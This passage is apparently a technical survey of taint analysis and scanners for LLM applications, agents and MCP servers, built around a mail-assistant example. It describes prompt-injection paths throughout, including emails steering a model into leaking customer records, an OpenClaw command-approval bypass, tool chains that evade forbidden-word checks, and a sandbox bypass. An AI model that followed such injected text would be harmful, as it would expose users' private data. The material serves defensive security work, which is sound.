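An estimate based on a single missed flaw is very rough. The application with that flaw stored the attacker's text during one exchange and used it in the next, but AgentFuzz tests only one request at a time. Longer chains may be common. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports 365 confirmed flaws in 19 of 20 agents, and 302 of those flaws required more than one tool.

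Running an application can also reveal problems that have little to do with data flow. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes a fuzzer that found 36 ways to exhaust the resources of 16 agents.

A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety than code that gives model output no path to a dangerous operation, because the attack's result depends on the model. AgentFuzz used GPT-4o throughout, and exploiting 14 of the 34 flaws required first getting around the model's refusals or the instructions in its prompt. A model that refused more often might have blocked those attacks, but the code would have been just as unsafe, and the next model might let them through. A static scanner would flag the path whichever model was used.

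### Which fixes a scanner can recognise

A developer who gets an alarm can fix the code in several ways. The scanner should then stop reporting the path, but only if the fix works.

**Parameterised queries** are the easiest to recognise because they are visible in the database call. Snyk gives the example of a chat application that saves each reply in an audit log. The developer builds the database command by joining the user's identifier, the time and the model's reply into one string. SQL in the reply can then become part of the command, a risk that is easy to miss because the program only stores the reply. Passing the reply as a query parameter prevents this.

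In flow 4, the model writes the entire command, so the company has to change the design. The model could return a request type, such as "order status", and an order number. The program would check the type against an allowlist, choose the matching fixed query, and pass the number as a parameter.

**Allowlists** are fairly easy to recognise if the code compares a value with a fixed list and stops when there is no match. Other checks are harder to judge. He et al. examined a component for ComfyUI, a visual workflow tool, that runs generated Python after rejecting certain functions. The list of forbidden functions was incomplete, and their test script used an unlisted function to create a file. In gpt-engineer, which edits code for users, the program checked that each file path began with the project's folder before working out where the path led, so a path could begin in the folder and end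 outside it.

Both programs had a check in the right place, so a scanner that accepts any check as a sanitizer would miss both flaws. But a scanner that accepts none would keep reporting safe code. Bisheng, one of the applications in the AgentFuzz study, has a strict enough check, which lets only specific numeric values reach a dangerous function. TaintP2X also raised some false alarms on paths that an allowlist or a path check had already blocked.

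**Sandboxes** are the hardest to recognise in the data flow because the generated code still reaches `exec`, and the sandbox only limits what that code can do. The sandbox's settings may also be in a deployment file that the scanner doesn't read. A team can add a rule that accepts a known sandbox, but the rule can't check whether the sandbox is strong. LLMSmith's developers got around the sandbox built into PandasAI, a data analysis library. For something like Vanna's charts, it is safer to run the code in the user's browser, which keeps it off the server, but the first use is slow and the choice of libraries is limited.

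An instruction in the prompt should never count as a sanitizer. The prompt for Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent included an instruction to reject requests with potential security risks, but AgentFuzz still found an exploitable flaw in the agent.

### A safe query for the wrong customer

Suppose the company has redesigned flow 4. The model returns an order number, and the program passes it as a parameter to this query:

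`SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`

A scanner correctly reports no SQL injection, because no order number can change the command. But the model may return another customer's order number, either because an email asked for that order or because the model got a digit wrong. The database then returns that customer's address, and flow 5 sends it out.

The scanner misses this because it checks whether data can become part of a command, not whether this customer has permission to read this row. The query includes nothing about permission. An ordinary web form can have the same flaw, but a developer may remember that visitors can type any number into a form, whereas a number from the company's own model looks more trustworthy.

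The fix is to add a second condition:

`SELECT status, address FROM orders WHERE order_number = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The customer's identifier has to come from the program's own identity check. If it comes from the model's reply, the second condition gives no protection, because whoever steers the model can choose both values. A custom taint-analysis rule could catch this by treating the identifier as a sink and flagging any model output that reaches it.

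That rule wouldn't flag a query with no customer condition at all. *Output handling (LLM02)*, an internal security policy from the company Bizzi, describes a run-time check that rejects any query without the user's tenant filter, the condition that keeps one client's data separate from another's. Bizzi also gives the model a read-only database account, which prevents destructive queries but doesn't stop a query from reading another client's data, which is the harm here.

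If the model still writes whole queries, confirming that a filter is present isn't enough. The filter could name the wrong customer, or another condition in the query could override it. Limiting the database account to the sender's own rows avoids both problems. A code scanner may not be able to confirm this limit, because an administrator can set permissions outside the repository, but the company can test it by connecting as one customer and requesting another customer's order.

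## Deciding whether data passes through the model call

CodeQL's prompt queries stop where text enters the prompt, and TaintP2X starts from the model's reply. Neither can determine whether a particular email influenced a particular database query, because the model call lies between them. Xu and colleagues study this gap. They state it in terms of their formula for a model call:

o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ])

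An analyser needs to know, for each placeholder value pᵢ, whether it affects the output o.

An analyser can determine from an ordinary function's code which inputs affect its output. Suppose a function takes a first name, a surname and a customer number, and returns the two names joined together. Its dataflow summary is that the output depends on the names but not on the number. The analyser can work this out once and use it for every call.

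A model has no such code for a scanner to read, and whether data passes through the call depends on the prompt template. The model may copy an email's words under one template and reduce the same email to "yes" or "no" under another.

### The cost of the two crude answers

Without a summary, an analyser can propagate either nothing or everything through the call. If it propagates nothing, the scan reports no findings on the path an attacker would use.

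Propagating every label from the prompt to the reply never misses a flow through the call, but the labels spread too far. The one-word reply "complaint" counts as payment data because the customer's record was in the prompt. If the program puts that word into the next prompt, everything the model writes from it counts as payment data too. *Sightline* calls this "label creep". After a few calls, nearly all the data has every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to check.

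### How PRISM estimates the missing summary

PRISM, the method of Xu and colleagues, works from examples:

1. A program that uses a language model finds each model call in the source code and lists its placeholders.
2. It infers a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code and fills in the template.
3. It sends the prompt to a model and keeps the output.
4. Several models compare each placeholder's value with the output and choose labels for what happened to it. PRISM keeps the labels they agree on.
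5. A fixed rule turns the labels into a yes or no for each placeholder.

The labels depend partly on how much of the value survives. PRISM has five levels, shown here with examples from the mail assistant:

| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The exact words | An order number from the email appears in the query |
| 3 | The meaning, in other words | "Where's my stuff?" becomes "delivery enquiry" |
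| 2 | The main points | A long complaint becomes a two-sentence summary |
| 1 | A single signal | The email becomes the category "complaint" |
| 0 | Nothing visible | The payment history leaves no trace in an answer about opening hours |

The labels also depend on the output's form, which can be natural language, structured data such as JSON, or executable code such as SQL. Combining level and form gave the researchers 15 labels. They then reviewed 200 real examples and added ten more labels, and a second review produced no new ones. The 25 labels include "Translation", "Binary Decision" and "CLI Commands", and a placeholder can have several.

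Four labels count as blocked. "Ignored" means the value had no visible effect. "Missing Context" and "Missing Capabilities" mean the model lacked the information or the tools to use it, and "Policy Refusal" means the model declined. PRISM treats a placeholder as unreachable only if all its labels are among these four. The rule for the whole call is then:

o is tainted if at least one pᵢ is both tainted and reachable.

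This is cautious in one respect. "Mostly Common Knowledge", the label for output that barely depends on the value, still counts as reachable.

### The email and the customer record

Suppose a customer emails to ask where order 4417 is, and the model replies with a database query containing that number. Data from the email (flow 1) has passed through the model call at level 4, in executable form. Because the email is untrusted, the query is too, and the analyser can now connect flow 1 to flow 4.

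The customer's record (flow 2) is reachable if the query contains the customer number from it. When the program puts the whole record into one placeholder, that number makes the payment history count as reachable too. With a separate placeholder for each field, the payment history would probably get the label "Ignored", and the analyser would stop treating the query as payment data.

A developer who sees that label might also ask why the program sends the payment history at all. Removing it from the prompt is safer than relying on the model to keep ignoring it.

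### How often the model ignores a value

Xu and colleagues applied PRISM to 8,119 placeholder-output pairs from open-source Python applications and found that only about 7% were fully blocked. *Sightline*, which shares two authors with PRISM, used a newer collection and four small open models, and found that 12–14% of placeholders didn't reach the output.

Propagating everything is therefore usually correct for the model call itself. A test on program slicing, which finds all the code that could affect a given point in a program, supports this. PRISM could not rule out any placeholder variable in 263 of the 295 files. It removed code in only 14 files, with an average reduction of 23% in those files and 1.1% across all 295.

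### The test on dangerous operations

Xu and colleagues then tested whether PRISM helps with security. They used 353 pairs, each consisting of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running code or a database query. Reviewers had checked each pair and decided that someone who controlled the placeholder could influence the operation in 110 of them.

Assuming that all data passes through the model call found all 110 true cases but raised 243 false alarms, for an F1 of 47.5%. Asking a language model directly gave an F1 of 50.0% to 62.8%, depending on the model. PRISM scored 78.6% to 81.7% across four model families, one of which was not used in the labelling.

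This is a large improvement, but the baseline is weaker than a real scanner because it raises an alarm for all 353 pairs, even if no code connects the model's output to the operation. An ordinary taint analyser that marked the whole output as tainted would still trace it through the code, as TaintP2X does, and so would avoid many of those alarms.

PRISM's score also includes a step in which a language model checks the code that follows the call. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues reported that the labels alone cleared only 41 of the 353 pairs and gave an F1 of 51.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from checking the code. Splitting the problem probably helps, because a model asked one direct question has to judge both what the prompt does and where the output goes.

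The published error counts are also inconsistent with the published F1 scores. Xu and colleagues state that PRISM made 17 misses and 17 false alarms. With 110 real flows, that leaves 93 correct alarms, so precision, recall and F1 would all be 93/110 (84.5%). The best F1 in their results is 81.7%. The discrepancy is too small to change the ranking, but at least one of the figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

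### A flaw in OpenClaw's command approvals

Xu and colleagues also tested PRISM on six real flaws in the OpenClaw agent, each before and after its fix. PRISM classified all 12 cases correctly. One of the flaws was CVE-2026-22175, in which an attacker's message could end up as a command on the user's computer:

1. The message enters the prompt.
2. The model turns it into a tool call that runs a command.
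3. OpenClaw compares the command with a list of those the user has approved.
4. The command runs and can, for example, read the password file.

The fault was in step 3. Some programs, such as BusyBox, can run many other commands inside them. According to GitHub's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), when a user permanently approved a command run through such a program, OpenClaw stored the outer program instead of the inner command. Any later command run through the same program then passed the check. The fix ties the approval to the inner command and denies it when OpenClaw can't identify that command. NIST's *CVE-2026-22175 Detail* lists the flaw under CWE-184 (incomplete list of disallowed inputs), an ordinary software weakness.

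PRISM's result is hard to reconcile with this fix. Xu and colleagues report that in all six fixed cases the model either ignored the injected text or refused to act on it, and they attribute the change to the patches. But this patch changed only what OpenClaw does after the model replies, so a correct summary of the model call should be the same before and after the patch. PRISM may have given the right verdict for the wrong reason, either because OpenClaw told the model that the command had been denied or because the model answered differently in another run.

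Twelve cases is also a very small sample. A method that is wrong 20% of the time would get all 12 right about 7% of the time if the cases were independent (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). They aren't independent, because each fixed version is paired with a vulnerable one. They are also a selected group, since newer models no longer reproduce many of the reported OpenClaw flaws.

### Ordinary values and hostile ones

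PRISM's most serious weakness is that its labels come from sample runs with ordinary values. Each run covers only one combination of values, but a scanner can safely drop a placeholder only if no value of it could change the output, whatever the other placeholders contain.

If the sample email in the mail assistant asks about a parcel, the model might ignore the customer's payment history. But a hostile email could tell the model to list everything it knows about the customer, and the answer would then include the payment history. The label on the payment history would have to change because the email changed, even though the record itself is the same. An email's own influence can also stay hidden. If the template tells the model to forward legal threats to a lawyer, the output for an ordinary email may show no sign of that rule, while a threatening email would determine where the message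 goes.

This happens in practice. Of the 353 pairs, 30 were labelled "Ignored", and four of those (13%) were real flows that an attacker could use. Pairs with this label were less likely to be real flows than pairs overall (31%), but 13% is still too high for a scanner to discard the alarm.

Xu and colleagues describe PRISM as sound relative to its labels, meaning that the rule drops no reachable placeholder if the labels are right. To support the labels, they report that three models agreed substantially on them, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.77, or 0.72 when human experts were included. Xu and colleagues also estimate a 0.09% chance that the next file would need a new label.

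Neither measurement covers hostile values. Everyone who labels a pair sees the same output, so they can all agree that the model ignored one value without knowing what it would do with another. And a complete set of labels doesn't guarantee that each placeholder has the right label.

*Sightline* reports that 96–98% of verdicts stayed the same when other models inferred 100 values again and the calls were rerun, which offers some reassurance about ordinary values. But it also reports 84 real flows where one replacement value left the output unchanged and another changed it. A test that tried only the first replacement would have missed these flows.

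PRISM's tests also covered only single calls. In the mail assistant, a query result from one call goes into the next prompt, so a wrong "Ignored" in the first call can hide a flow through all the later ones.

### Measuring what the model reads

*Sightline* takes its evidence from attention, the numerical weights inside a model that set how much it draws on each earlier token when writing a new one. For a recorded call, Sightline adds up the output's attention to each placeholder. It keeps a separate total for each of the model's many attention units (1,152 in one model tested).

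A model can attend to text that has no effect on its answer, such as a line of dashes between two documents. The researchers therefore trained a simple statistical classifier on labelled calls to recognise which attention patterns indicate that the model used the text.

Sightline takes about 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, whereas labelling with a language model takes about 13 seconds and 10,000 tokens per placeholder. Sightline can't access the attention of closed models, so it runs the recorded prompt and output through an open model and measures that model's attention instead. In tests where four open models stood in for one another, this was about as accurate as measuring the original model's attention.

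A user can also set how many real flows the tool may miss. At a limit of 1%, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the false flows, depending on the model. For 1,000 placeholders, of which about 130 don't reach the output, that means:

- removing roughly 57 to 85 false flows;
- missing about 9 of the 870 real ones.

That may be a good tradeoff for limiting label creep, but it is less attractive for a security scan, because an attacker could use one of those nine flows.

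The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. Attackers have an incentive to write unusual text. In a test with an agent, no attack got past a rule that blocked actions based on untrusted data, but the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

*Sightline* also proves that low attention can't rule out a flow. In one constructed example, a placeholder receives only about two billionths of the model's attention, yet a different value would reverse the output. None of the real flows in the paper's data had attention nearly that low, but the proof shows why inspecting the model's internals during one recorded call can't establish what would happen for all possible values.

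### Copied content and influenced decisions

Data flow is also harder to trace in agents, because text from one step can affect an action many steps later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which analyses recordings of complete agent runs. Its sources are tools that return outside text, such as a web search, and its sinks are tools that have effects, such as one that sends email. For each sink, it tries to work out which source contributed.

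NeuroTaint distinguishes explicit from implicit influence. Influence is explicit if content from the source appears in the sink's arguments, even reworded, as when an order number from an email ends up in a query. It is implicit if the source changes what the agent does but none of the source's content appears in those arguments. For example, an email might lead the mail assistant to look up the sender's entire payment history, using a query that contains a table name and a customer number, neither of which came from the email.

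To find explicit influence, NeuroTaint runs up to four checks and stops when one succeeds:

- It adds a unique marker to the source text and looks for the marker in the sink's arguments.
- It compares the wording of the two texts.
- It compares their meaning, using lists of numbers that represent each text.
- It splits a long source into pieces and compares each piece, since one hostile sentence can get lost in a long page.

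If none succeeds, NeuroTaint looks for implicit influence. It replaces the source's text in the recording with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

The tool also keeps its labels when an agent saves text to memory, and restores them when the agent reads that text in a later session. If the mail assistant saved a summary of each conversation, NeuroTaint could connect an instruction in Monday's email to a query on Thursday.

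### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. The source influences the sink in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1%, a recall of 93.5% and an F1 of 92.8%. Fides, which enforces flow rules while an agent runs, had an F1 of 52.2%, less than the 66.7% a tool would get by flagging every scenario.

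| Scenario | Number | NeuroTaint correct |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: the marker survives | 15 | 15 |
| Influence: similar wording | 45 | 45 |
| Influence: same meaning in other words | 85 | 75 |
| Influence: small part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Influence: on the decision only | 40 | 37 |
| No influence: same topic | 14 | 0 |
| No influence: general knowledge explains the output | 6 | 5 |
| No influence: other | 180 | 179 |

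NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 implicit cases, which is impressive because comparing texts can't detect them. Its failure on all 14 same-topic cases is a problem for the mail assistant, whose answers are nearly always on the same topic as the email. If half of the 200 harmless scenarios had been same-topic cases and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 65%.

NeuroTaint normally reports a match in meaning at a similarity of 0.60, but Cai and colleagues state that "safe-control policies" used 0.95. If this means that harmless scenarios had the stricter threshold, the setting depended on the right answer, and the reported number of false alarms is too low.

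The agent in the main test ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. When the researchers replaced it with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. They suggest that stronger models resist some attacks, so the hostile text never influences a sink. That is plausible, but the benchmark labels each scenario by what it was meant to do, so an attack that the agent resists still counts as a miss for NeuroTaint. The recall figure therefore doesn't separate resisted attacks from flows that NeuroTaint failed to detect.

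NeuroTaint and Fides scored almost the same on two older benchmarks that measure unsafe actions. This doesn't contradict the TaintBench result, because an agent can act unsafely for reasons unrelated to an outside source. But it means the evidence for NeuroTaint's large advantage comes from a benchmark its own developers designed.

Using a language model to review flagged cases may make false alarms manageable. After NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, Cai and colleagues asked several language models which of the flagged actions a security filter should block. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and only 8 of the 187 real cases. However, its instructions told it to treat the benchmark's test markers as sensitive content, and a company's own data wouldn't contain such markers.

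The check for implicit influence has two weaknesses. It relies on a language model to predict what the agent would have done without the email. Rerunning the agent several times without the email would give better evidence, but would be slower and more expensive. The check also removes only one source at a time. Email threads often quote earlier messages, so the same instruction may reach the agent from two sources, and removing either one leaves the other in place. *Sightline* measured how duplicates affect methods that remove text. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the simplest removal method fell from at least 92.9 to between 54.0 and 68.8 when the prompt contained two extra copies of the value.

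### What each method can see

| Method | Evidence | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Propagating nothing | Source code | Misses every flow through the model |
| Propagating everything | Source code | Can't tell which values mattered |
| PRISM | A sample run of each call | Misses effects that appear only with other values |
| Sightline | Attention in a recorded call | May miss flows in calls unlike those it learned from |
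| NeuroTaint | Recordings of complete agent runs | Can't cover actions nobody recorded, and confuses shared topics with influence |

A developer can use any of these methods before the application has customers, although PRISM, Sightline and NeuroTaint need test runs. For the mail assistant's incoming email, propagating everything is the best default, because an attacker chooses the text and most placeholders affect the output anyway. PRISM's labels can help a developer decide which alarms to look at first, but they are less suitable for deleting alarms, because four of the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored" were real flows.

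NeuroTaint is more useful once the assistant is running. If the assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, an engineer could use the recording to find the email responsible, even if that email arrived days earlier. But the company would need to record every tool call and its result, along with the model's intermediate reasoning, which some providers don't reveal. The recordings would also contain customers' emails and records, adding to the sensitive data in flow 6.

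## Analysing agents, tools and MCP servers

In an agent, the model chooses which functions to run and in what order. Suppose the company rebuilds its mail assistant this way and gives the model three tools, `read_email`, `look_up_customer` and `send_email`. The model requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the next prompt, and this repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

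In the original assistant, the code fixed the order of these steps. In the agent, no line of code connects `look_up_customer` to `send_email`, even though the model can call one after the other. A scanner that follows only the calls in the code will miss that connection. *AgentFlow* assumes instead that an agent may use any tool the program gives it. This assumption covers every sequence of tool calls the model might make, but also many that never happen.

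The scanner also has to find the tools, which MCP servers declare in different ways. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 100 MCP server projects in Python and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript. Only 54 of the Python projects and 30 of the JavaScript or TypeScript projects declared their tools right beside the function. In 44 of the JavaScript or TypeScript projects, a general handler receives the tool's name and picks the function to run. A scanner that looks only for declarations beside the function would find no tools in many of these projects.

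Two companies could run identical code with very different risks, because permissions may be set outside the code. The database account determines what `look_up_customer` can read, and a setting on an MCP server may determine whether a person has to approve each email.

### Three versions of one tool

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* compares three versions of a tool that runs a command on a computer:

| Version | What the code does with the model's argument | What the model can run |
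|---|---|---|
| Open | Runs it as a command | Any command |
| Overwritten | Replaces it with a fixed command and runs that | Only the fixed command |
| Allowlisted | Runs it only if it is on a list of permitted commands | Commands on the list |

A scanner that searches for the command-running function flags all three versions alike. Tracing the data clears the overwritten version, because the model's argument never reaches the command. In the allowlisted version the argument can still reach the command, so the scanner must also recognise the allowlist check.

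Even with a list of approved commands, someone has to judge whether the list is strict enough. OpenClaw also checked commands against an approved list, and attackers could get around it. Allowing every command isn't always a flaw, because a developer may want a coding agent to run any command inside a disposable sandbox.

### How AgentSecGraph gathers evidence

The same paper presents AgentSecGraph, an October 2026 tool that collects evidence about each dangerous operation and leaves the verdict to a person. It works in four steps:

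1. It searches the code for candidate operations, such as running commands, changing files, querying databases and calling outside tools. The search is deliberately broad.
2. It translates each framework's way of declaring tools into a common format. This shows which function parameters the model can fill in, and those parameters become sources.
3. It traces backwards from the values an operation uses. The trace ends when it reaches a source or a constant.
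4. It records any signs of a trust boundary, a guard or a permission, along with the type of effect the operation has.

For the allowlisted tool, AgentSecGraph produces a small graph in which the model's argument "may" influence the command and the allowlist "may" guard it. The labels use "may" because AgentSecGraph doesn't test whether the path can run or whether the guard works.

AgentSecGraph analysed 67 repositories in 51 minutes on a laptop and found 23,866 candidate operations.

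| Evidence found | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A data path from a source to the operation | 9,821 | 41.15% |
| A possible guard | 3,075 | 12.88% |
| A recognised framework construct | 749 | 3.14% |
| A permission | 0 | 0% |

These shares cover only the paths and guards that AgentSecGraph could detect, and the true numbers may be quite different. It mostly traces data locally, so it can lose a path that runs through several functions, and it analyses JavaScript and TypeScript less well than Python. It found a data path for 84% of operations that write files, but for only 11% of calls to outside tools and 2% of browser actions, which are among the operations that distinguish agents from ordinary programs.

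The paper also reports that the full graph preserved 91.1% of the relevant context in nine test cases, compared with 20.0% for a bare list of operations. The list was almost guaranteed to score lower, because the researchers made it by deleting the other evidence from the graph.

### Alarm volume

If every candidate raised an alarm, a team would have to read about 356 per repository on average. Keeping only candidates with a data path leaves about 147. Also dropping every candidate with a possible guard would leave at least 9,821 − 3,075 = 6,746, or about 100 per repository. Reviewing those 100 at ten minutes each would take roughly two days, and the team would have skipped every operation with a badly written guard.

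Most of those alarms may not point to a vulnerability. The researchers reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories in isolated runs, with harmless substitutes for dangerous effects. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure to the developers, and 20 had guards or other limits that prevented harm under the tested conditions. It therefore makes more sense to review such alarms than to block a release whenever one appears.

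The 22 cases are not a random sample, so we can't infer from the one vulnerability among them that about 4.5% of the candidates, or nearly 1,100, are vulnerabilities. The researchers needed behaviours they could reproduce, and a panel of five language models helped decide which candidates people looked at first. This could have made real flaws either more or less common among the 22 than among the other candidates.

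A sample of 22 is also too small to give a useful estimate. Even in a random sample, one vulnerability in 22 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%, or from fewer than 30 flaws to more than 5,000.

### Paths from prompts to tools

*AgentFlow* better tests how often such alarms are right, because its developers checked a sample of their tool's reports. The tool, also called AgentFlow, recognises 143 ways of declaring agents, tools and other parts in five Python frameworks. In the paper's example, a research agent searches the web and can hand its work to a second agent that sends email. AgentFlow draws the path from the research agent through the handover to the email tool, and shows that a person must approve each email.

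Across 5,399 projects, it reported risky paths from a prompt to a sensitive tool in 238 (4.4%). Those projects had 4,357 findings, an average of about 18 each. The most common effect was sending data outside the application, found in 129 projects.

Two of the researchers inspected 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the data path was real but the researchers considered the operation at the end harmless:

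- 13 involved reading local files without changing them;
- 7 were database queries that could only read;
- 5 were calculator-style tools that couldn't run general code.

It is fair to exclude the calculators, but whether to exclude the other 20 depends on what each tool can read. In the mail assistant, a read-only query is enough to leak another customer's address. If all 20 could expose private data, the precision would be 93% rather than 73%. A team should therefore decide what counts as harm in its own application before relaxing a scanner's rules for read-only operations.

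The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had sensitive tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. The main causes included custom command wrappers and tools that the program attaches at run time.

### Permissions in configuration files

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) addresses a gap in AgentSecGraph's evidence by scanning configuration files as well as code. The tool has separate scanners for tracing data through Python code, looking for passwords and access keys, reading MCP configuration files, and looking for excessive privileges. For example, the MCP scanner warns if a server can access too much of the file system or comes from an unverified source.

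Agent Audit also gives each finding a confidence score. A dangerous operation starts at 0.90 inside a tool, because a model may control the tool's input, and at 0.55 in an ordinary function. If the code contains a recognised check, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20, which lowers an operation inside a tool from 0.90 to 0.18. It suppresses findings below 0.30 as likely false alarms.

This reduces noise, but one of the recognised checks only tests a value's type, and confirming that a command is text doesn't make it safe to run. Unless another rule raised the score, a developer could hide a real flaw from the scanner by adding a type check.

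Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95.2% and a precision of 87.0%. Semgrep, a general code scanner, found 10 of the 42 and raised no false alarms. Much of the difference arises because the benchmark includes 10 vulnerabilities in MCP configurations and 12 exposed credentials. Semgrep found only one of those 22, and nine of the other 20.

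An outside test was much less favourable. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, compared their own auditing tool with Agent Audit and the agent fuzzer AgentFuzz on two open-source applications. They counted only vulnerabilities they could validate.

| Application | Agent Audit | AgentFuzz | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Aider | 3 | 0 | 8 |

In Langflow, for instance, Agent Audit reported dummy keys in test files as exposed credentials. Lv and colleagues argue that a static scanner cannot determine whether an agent will reach a weakness or whether a guard will stop it at run time. They have an interest in their own tool doing well, and they tested only two applications. But the gap between Agent Audit's 95% recall on a benchmark and its lack of validated flaws in Langflow is a good reason to try a scanner on one's own code before relying on its published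 scores.

### Known flaws in MCP servers

An MCP server offers tools to any application that connects to it, so its developers may not know which model will fill in the arguments or what text that model has read. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (July 2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers. In 43 of them (81%), untrusted input reached a dangerous operation, which is the pattern taint analysis looks for. Command injection, where input becomes part of a command that the server runs, accounted for 27. Three quarters of the vulnerabilities could be triggered when a model called a tool, and the rest when the server registered its tools.

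The 81% share is encouraging for scanner builders, but it may be too high for MCP servers in general. The cases come from public databases and bug reports, and people may be more likely to find and report familiar flaws. When choosing projects to search for bug reports, the researchers also left out those that define their tools at run time, which are among the hardest to scan.

Repairs took an average of 37 days and changed about 204 lines of code. Four of 41 repaired vulnerabilities were still exploitable. In Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, the developers added a check to stop the tool from opening addresses on internal networks, but a user pointed out that the check could be bypassed.

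The study proposes a different defence, which adds warnings to tool descriptions and prompts the model to reconsider each call. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions it examined contained any security guidance. In a test with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the defence cut successful attacks from 56.6% of attempts to 0.04%. Warnings about the wrong vulnerability, without the reconsideration step, still cut them to 9.9%, so part of the effect may come from making the model more suspicious in general. The test contained only malicious requests, so it doesn't show how many legitimate ones the model would refuse. Like any instruction in a prompt, the warnings shouldn't count as a sanitizer.

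Hou and colleagues built a scanner for MCP servers, MCP-BiFlow, which traces data in two directions. It follows a tool's arguments to dangerous operations, and it follows outside content, such as a web page, into the tool's reply and so towards the model's next prompt. On 32 known vulnerabilities, MCP-BiFlow found 30, compared with:

- 11 for MCPScan, another scanner made for MCP;
- 10 for Snyk's scanner;
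- 8 for Semgrep;
- 1 for CodeQL with its default queries.

All 32 cases were vulnerable, so this test doesn't measure false alarms. When Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 servers, it produced 549 groups of alarms. They rejected 216 of these in a first review, often because the user couldn't control where a request went. They eventually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

That is about one group of alarms for every 28 servers, far fewer than AgentSecGraph's 356 candidates per repository. The two tools count different things. MCP-BiFlow reports only complete paths and tries to remove those with effective guards, while AgentSecGraph lists every operation that might deserve attention. MCP-BiFlow's output is much easier to review, but the team has to trust that what it leaves out is safe.

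### Harmless alone, dangerous together

The tools on a server can each pass review individually and still be unsafe in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One runs commands but rejects any that contain forbidden words, and the other writes files. An attacker can get the model to write a forbidden command into a file and then run the file. The command that runs the file contains no forbidden word, so the check lets it through.

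One tool can affect another even if neither tool's function calls the other's, so Zha and colleagues' SCAN-MCP uses a language model to work out what each tool reads and does. It links two tools if something one outputs or saves could affect the other. Fixed rules then remove links that don't fit the code.

Across 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 31% of which involved a chain of tools. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 reports from 100 of the servers. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. The harmful effect never occurred when they ran only the last tool of a confirmed chain, so testing that tool by itself would have missed all 19. The 95% precision for chains is promising, but it is based on 20 reports.

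ChainFuzzer, by Wu and colleagues, tests chains of tools in running agents. In 20 applications with 998 tools, it found 199 tools whose inputs could reach a dangerous operation, then traced back from each to tools that could supply the input. The link can be direct, as when a download tool opens an address returned by a search, or indirect, as when one tool saves a file that another reads later. Tracing these links produced 2,388 possible chains. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found every link correct in 183.

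ChainFuzzer then writes a request meant to lead the agent through the chain, and revises it if the agent does something else. In a sample of 200 chains, the first request led the agent through the whole chain in only 27% of runs, but the revised request did so in 95%. Many of these chains might therefore seldom occur by accident, but an attacker can also revise requests to trigger them.

Outside content, such as a web page, triggered 140 of the 365 flaws that ChainFuzzer confirmed. The other 225 required a malicious user. Those are serious in an online service open to strangers, but matter much less in an assistant that runs on the user's own computer with the user's own permissions.

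### Recording the combination of flows 2 and 5

The most dangerous pair of tools in the rebuilt mail assistant is `look_up_customer`, which brings a customer's record into the prompt (flow 2), and `send_email`, which sends the model's text out of the company (flow 5). Together, they let the model send any customer's record to anyone, although looking up a record discloses nothing to outsiders by itself and sending an email is harmless if the prompt contains nothing private.

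ChainFuzzer would probably miss this pair because it looks for unsafe commands, code, network requests, page templates and database queries, not ordinary emails. SCAN-MCP looks for chains within one server, so it would miss the pair if the database and email tools were on different servers. The team therefore needs its own record of what each tool can contribute to a leak.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) provides useful labels for this. It sorts MCP tools by whether they bring in outside content, access private data or send data over a network, and considers combinations both within and across servers. Of 12,230 tools, it flagged 5,666 as potentially risky, so a label is a reason to check a tool's combinations rather than to ban it. For the mail assistant, the labels are:

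| Tool | Brings in outside text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Yes | The sender's own email | No |
| `look_up_customer` | Yes, such as delivery notes that customers typed | Yes | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |

The labels also reduce the number of pairs to review. An agent with 50 tools, about the average in ChainFuzzer's test, has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. If eight of its tools read private data and four others send data out, only 8 × 4 = 32 pairs go directly from private data to an outside recipient. Longer chains still need review, because a third tool might save private data in a file that a sending tool later attaches.

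The team can then write an entry for each dangerous pair and add it to the threat model:

- **Tools:** `look_up_customer`, then `send_email`.
- **How data passes between them:** through the prompt, with no direct call in the code.
- **Possible harm:** a customer's record reaches somebody else.
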